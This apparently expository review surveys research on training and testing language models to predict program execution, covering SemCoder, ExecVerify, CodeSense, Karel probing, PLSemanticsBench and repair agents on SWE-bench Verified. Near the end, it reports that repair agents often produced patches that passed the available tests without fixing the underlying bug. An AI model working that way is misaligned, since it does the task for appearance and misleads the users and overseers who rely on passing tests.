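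*NExT* shows that a stronger teacher isn't essential. The SemCoder ablation uses only the trace format from *NExT*, but Ni and colleagues also had a method for producing explanations. They gave Google's PaLM 2 model faulty programs with real traces, had it write explanations and fixes, and trained it on the explanations that led to correct fixes. This raised the share of programs it repaired by 26.1 percentage points on one test and 14.3 on another. Ding and colleagues say they relied on OpenAI's models because DeepSeekCoder was too small. They recommend trying something similar to Ni's method with a larger base model, which could write its own monologues.

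Wang and colleagues used the same DeepSeekCoder base as SemCoder and found little benefit from SemCoder-style explanations in bug-fixing data. Their experiment can't settle whether such explanations help, because a second stage of training used SemCoder's own datasets. Even their "trace-free" model had therefore probably learned from monologues, which would explain why its score on CruxEval output prediction rose from 40.4% before training to 56.6%.

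In the most direct criticism, *ExecVerify* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) argues that SemCoder's training objective rewards a model for matching the teacher's text. A wrong value for a variable is only one mismatched token among hundreds, so a model may learn to sound like the teacher without following the run. When Tang, Ye and colleagues used SemCoder's method to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a newer model of about the same size, its accuracy rose from 61.0% to 66.7% on output prediction and fell from 66.0% to 65.3% on input prediction. Part of the reason may be that the exercises were too easy, since Qwen could already solve about 70% of a random sample.

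Tang and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, in which the model attempts each problem several times and training strengthens whatever produced the better attempts. A Python interpreter checked the answers. They compared several versions:

| Training of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | CruxEval output (%) | CruxEval input (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 66.0 |
| SemCoder's method | 66.7 | 65.3 |
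| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 74.9 | 76.5 |
| The same, after imitating a stronger model | 83.5 | 84.3 |
| The same, with rewards for intermediate steps too | 85.6 | 81.0 |

The model in the third row was trained without explanations from a teacher, so training on checked answers alone can teach a model a good deal about execution. First training the model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning added about 8 points. In the last row, the reward for output prediction was effectively R = R_output + R_steps. R_output is 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise, and R_steps is the share of up to ten questions the model gets right about which line runs next or what value a variable holds. This reward made little difference to CruxEval scores, but it raised accuracy on a separate test of following a program's path from 51.4% to 73.0%.

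The comparison with SemCoder is not quite fair, because Tang and colleagues also used harder programs, keeping only those that Qwen got right in at most three of ten attempts. Their results show that a model can learn execution without copying explanations, but not that SemCoder merely copied them.

They also found some benefit for writing code. After further reinforcement learning on programming problems, the model with the full execution training averaged 57.1% across several code-writing tests, compared with 53.9% for a model without the execution training. The first model had more training overall, which may account for some of the difference. When the execution training rewarded only final answers, the average was 54.6% to 54.9%.

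Other researchers have kept the English explanations but tied them more closely to real runs. In *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision*, a language model rewords a recorded trace as if a person were working through the code, and it must keep the recorded values. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) describes a similar conversion followed by a verification step. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), a model adds print statements to contest solutions known to be correct, and the explanation is based on the printed values, partly to avoid needing a much stronger teacher. All three methods should reduce the flawed steps that Ding and colleagues found, although a language model can still introduce errors when it rewords a trace.

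### Using explanations to fix code

Before SemCoder, Ray's group trained models to correct their own programs. Ding, Min and colleagues (2024), in *CYCLE*, found that when they showed StarCoder, a 3-billion-parameter code model, its own faulty program and the failed tests, it returned an exact copy of the program 64.8% of the time. They trained models of 350 million to 3 billion parameters to produce a correct solution from the problem description, a faulty attempt and the test results, including the expected and actual outputs. They hid 5% of the tokens in the faulty attempt to discourage copying. With up to four corrections, the smallest CYCLE model improved from 14.0% to 20.7% on HumanEval, while a model trained only on correct solutions improved from 12.2% to 14.0%. Without the test results, the CYCLE model reached only 15.9%, so it was using them. However, the same tests supplied the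 feedback and determined the score, and a programmer would not always have such a complete set.

For SemCoder, Ding and colleagues built a debugging dataset called PyX-R. Each of its 18,473 examples contains a problem, a faulty program, an explanation of what went wrong and a corrected program that passes the tests. In the earlier version of the paper, training on PyX-R raised one Magicoder model's HumanEval score from 66.5% to 78.0% after five rounds of correction. The stronger Magicoder-S-DS rose only from 82.9% to 83.5%.

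They also compared giving the model a real trace of a failed run, in the NExT format, with giving it only the failed test and having it write a monologue about what must have happened. SemCoder-S reached 86.0% on HumanEval with real traces and 85.4% with monologues, a difference of one problem. This is the best evidence in the paper that a monologue can replace a trace, although the traces may not have added much. The instruction-following version of DeepSeekCoder, which did not have SemCoder's training, reached 84.8% with real traces.

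Ding and colleagues suggest, as future work, that a model could also use monologues to check its own code without running it. The model would draft a program, write a forward monologue for each example in the task description, and correct any mismatch before answering. In their debugging experiment, the monologue replaced only the trace, and someone still had to run the tests to find out the program was wrong.

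## Tests of what models already know about running programs

TRACED and SemCoder both start from the claim that existing models are bad at predicting what a program does when it runs. Ray and Wei Le helped test that claim on a large scale in *CodeSense* (Roy, Chen and colleagues, ICLR 2026). The team collected functions from 744 real software projects in Python, C and Java, recorded what happened when the functions ran, and turned the records into 4,483 questions for 14 models. Most earlier tests use short exercises, such as CruxEval's functions, which are 3 to 13 lines long and were written by a language model.

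### Questions about real code

This small function, from the researchers' conference slides, is simpler than the code in the test but shows what they ask:

```
1  def data(lst):
2      val = 0
3      for i in range(len(lst)):
4          val += lst[i] + 5
5      if val > 10:
6          return val
7      return 0
```

For the input [1, 2, 3], the loop adds 6, 7 and 8 to `val`, which ends at 21.

| Task | Question | Answer |
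|---|---|---|
| Statement | If val is 6 and lst[i] is 2, what is val after line 4? | 13 |
| Block | What is val after the first two statements, the assignment and the loop? | 21 |
| Loop | How many times does the loop run? | 3 |
| Branch | Does the run reach line 6? | yes |
| Approximate value | Which of several ranges contains val after the loop? | the range that includes 21 |
| Output | What does the function return? | 21 |
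| Input | Which list makes the function return 21? | [1, 2, 3] or [16], among others |

The C questions also cover pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses. The model has to decide whether two pointers hold the same address.

On blocks of a single statement, every model got less than 30% right in C and at most 50% right in Python. Models predicted outputs better in Python and Java than in C, but they struggled to predict inputs in Python. Roy and colleagues suggest that Python's high-level operations are harder to trace backwards. Models did well on simple assignments such as `a = 3` and worst on calls to functions defined elsewhere. Some of those errors may occur because a model can't work out the result of a call without seeing the function's code.

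Models that did fairly well on CruxEval did much worse here. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek fell from 75% to 37%, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 50% to 30%.

Answer format may explain part of the drop. An answer had to match the recorded value exactly, so a model that gave the right value in a different form got no credit. Scores rose considerably when the prompt included three worked examples, which suggests that the expected kind of answer had been unclear without them. Prompting the models to reason step by step hardly helped with single statements, which involve few steps.

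Models were better at choosing a range than at giving an exact value, though only after seeing an example of how the ranges worked. They also did well on questions about branches and pointers, but these are yes-or-no questions, so guessing would get about half right. With only 49 pointer questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of roughly 6 points.

The results are also dated, because the three commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) came out in 2024. The other models are small. Roy and colleagues conclude in their slides that "pre-training on raw code text is not sufficient". The models often failed the test, but it can't show why, because the researchers did not vary how any model was trained.

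### Can a model learn program states from text?

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a 350-million-parameter model from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in its training data. They used Karel, a teaching language whose programs steer a robot around a grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained five starting grids, the five grids that a program turned them into, and then the program, a list of six to ten commands such as `move` and `turnLeft`. The model was trained only to predict the next token. By the end of training, when given five new pairs of grids, it wrote a program that worked for all five 92.4% of the time.

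The training text never showed the grids in between. To find out whether the model kept track of them anyway, Jin and Rinard used a method called probing:

1. After each command the model wrote, they saved the numbers inside the model, averaged across its layers.
2. They ran the unfinished program to find out where the robot actually was.
3. They trained a small separate classifier, the probe, to work out the robot's direction, its position relative to the start and whether it faced an obstacle, using only the saved numbers.

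The best probe's three accuracies had a geometric mean of 82.3%. Over the second half of training, the probes' scores rose closely with the share of the model's programs that were correct.

Alternatively, the model's numbers might contain only a list of the commands so far, and the probe might have learned to execute that list. To test this, Jin and Rinard gave the commands new meanings, worked out where the robot would have gone under the new rules, and trained new probes on the same saved numbers. If the numbers held only a list of commands, the new probes should have done as well as the old ones.

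| Probe | Original meanings (%) | Left and right swapped (%) | All commands reassigned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Small network, one layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Small network, two layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every new probe did worse, so the model's numbers seem to fit the real meanings better. However, the two-layer probe still scored 76.1% under rules the model had never seen, so a high score alone proves little. The evidence is the drop in score, which ranges from 1.7 to 12.4 points. The larger drops are harder to interpret because the full reassignment makes four of the five commands turn the robot, up from two, so the new positions and directions may not be equally easy to predict. Swapping left and right avoids that problem but gives drops of only 1.7 to 5.9 points.

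This is evidence that predicting the next token can teach a model more than how programs look. But it doesn't show that source code alone is enough, because the grids in the training text record what programs did. The model therefore learned from execution data, though not from the intermediate steps. Tests in ordinary source files provide such records far less regularly. Jin and Rinard's programs were also much simpler than real software, with no loops or branches.

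### Changing the rules of the language

A model can sometimes predict a program's output without following the code, for example by recognising a sorting function and answering with the sorted list. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this ability from the ability to follow a program by changing what the symbols of a language mean.

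Their benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, uses a small language similar to C, and the prompt includes its complete formal rules. In one version, familiar operators trade meanings, so that + subtracts and 5 + 2 is 3. In another, letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators and keywords. The model has to give the final value of every variable. These are some of the scores on 162 short programs adapted by hand from coding exercises:

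| Model | Normal meanings, no rules in prompt (%) | Normal meanings (%) | Swapped meanings (%) | Unfamiliar symbols (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted to reason | 75 | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| QwQ-32B | 93 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

Most of these models coped better with symbols they had rarely seen than with familiar symbols that had new meanings. They evidently had more trouble ignoring what they already knew about + than applying a new rule. The way the rules were written also affected scores. On swapped meanings, QwQ-32B scored 7% with the rules in the table's notation, which breaks a run into very small steps, but 71% with a coarser notation.

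Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that models often rely on associations from training instead of the rules they are given. That fairly describes most of the models, but not Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lost only one point in the swapped version. The failures also don't show that a model will misjudge ordinary code, where + means addition. In the first column of scores, which matters more for Ray's argument, four of the five models predicted at least 93% of the short programs correctly without being given the rules.

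Long programs were much harder. On machine-generated programs with a median length of about 800 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 69% right with normal meanings and 39% with swapped ones. In another task, models had to list every rule that applied during a run and the state after each step. No model got more than 35% of these traces entirely right, even for the short programs.

Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, used the same language to test a simpler task, predicting whether a program runs and, if not, which rule it breaks. They tested only open models. One of the best, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, got 98% right on short programs with normal meanings, 71% with swapped meanings and 88% with new symbols. On the long machine-generated programs, it got 90%, 57% and 57%.

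New symbols hurt performance more than swapped meanings did in every model Marinov and colleagues tested, the reverse of the pattern in PLSemanticsBench. The choice of errors probably explains this. Four of the five kinds of error they planted, such as a `break` outside a loop, look the same after the operators trade meanings, while new symbols disguise nearly all of them.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026) found a different way to make memorised answers less useful. They asked models two linked questions about each program. Suppose a function doubles x and takes a branch if the result is above 6. The model would first predict which lines run for x = 3, then change x to a value that makes the branch run, such as 4. The researchers tested 13 models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, on 445 pairs of questions.

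Hasanov and colleagues found that models that did well on one type of question did not necessarily do well on both together. Some of this is expected, because a model that gets each question right 90% of the time will get both right only 81% of the time if its errors are independent. Some mid-sized and general-purpose models also beat larger models or ones trained specifically to reason.

### How newer models score

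Results in SemCoder's appendix already suggested that larger models could do well without its method. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, both from 2024, scored 82% on CruxEval output prediction, compared with about 65% for SemCoder.

In October 2026, Chen, Bucur and colleagues tested newer models on harder material in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*. They took 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to difficult contest problems, and made 400 cases with four questions each. For two questions, the model must give the program's output, one for an input that leads to a short run and the other for an input that leads to a longer run. For the other two, it must give the values of several variables in the longer run, at a point inside a loop and just after the loop ends. In one case, the program works through a string of zeros and ones, with 5 characters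 in the short input and 1,002 in the long one. The models could not use tools or run code.

| Model and reasoning setting | Output, short run (%) | Output, long run (%) | Values inside loop (%) | Values after loop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
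| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The drop from short to long runs is only partly due to length. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, a different input can also send the program down other branches and produce larger numbers or a longer answer. Scores for variable values are lower partly because the model has to get several values right at once. In the string program, the output is just one of the three values the model must give after the loop. A model might find the output with a formula, or by recognising the algorithm, without tracking the other two values.

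The test included one routine from a real library, a network-optimisation method in the Python package NetworkX. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 of the 120 questions about it correctly, and the other models answered none. A single routine can't represent library code in general, but the result suggests that success on contest programs may not carry over to real software.

The best models are good at predicting the output of short programs if they can reason first, so it is no longer true in general that models predict runtime behaviour badly. The same models are noticeably less reliable on long runs and on values partway through a run, and they are poor at all of these tasks when they have to answer immediately.

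These scores are harder to use as evidence for or against the claim that a lack of execution data causes the errors, because the companies have not published their training data. The training may well have included traces, or reinforcement learning in which an interpreter checked the model's answers. So neither the 93% score nor the low scores in CodeSense show whether text alone is enough.

Over all four questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.8% with high reasoning and 25.2% with minimal reasoning. Both settings probably use the same trained model, and therefore the same training data. If so, many of the errors at the minimal setting must come from too little reasoning to work through the program, rather than from not knowing what its statements do. Training on execution data could still help by teaching a model to reason more effectively.

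### Why not just run the code?

Coding agents, models that can use tools such as a command line, can often run a program instead of predicting its result. But running it is sometimes impractical or too slow, and Roy and colleagues point out that it may also be unsafe.

Running a program also tests only the inputs that someone tried. The CodeSense slides include a C function that multiplies its input by 23 and executes dangerous code only if the result is between 2,287 and 3,465. Only whole numbers from 100 to 150 trigger that code, so a tester who tried 0, 1 and 1,000 would see nothing wrong. Finding an input that triggers it requires reasoning backwards from the condition. Symbolic execution tools, which turn a program's conditions into equations and solve them, do this reliably in simple cases like this one, without a language model. A model's predictions are most useful where running the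 code and analysing it with such tools both fail.

Ray's group has also studied agents that can run code. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025; ISSTA 2026) examines how five repair agents handled the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The agents used GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024.

The agents did well on simple fixes but struggled with bugs that required more complicated logic. They often produced patches that passed the available tests without fixing the underlying problem. They also frequently failed to write a test that reproduced the reported bug, or chose the wrong existing tests to check that nothing else had broken. Most of them worked with simple command-line scripts and had no debugger.

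So agents that could run code still needed to understand it. To reproduce a bug, an agent has to find an input that triggers it, which is close to input prediction. A model that predicted execution better might choose better inputs, but Ceka and colleagues did not measure how well the agents' models did this, so their study can't establish whether poor prediction was the obstacle. They mostly recommend running code more effectively, with better tests earlier in the process and access to debuggers and program analysis. Meta's experiments with Code World Model fit that advice, since records of agents at work improved its software repair but execution traces did not.
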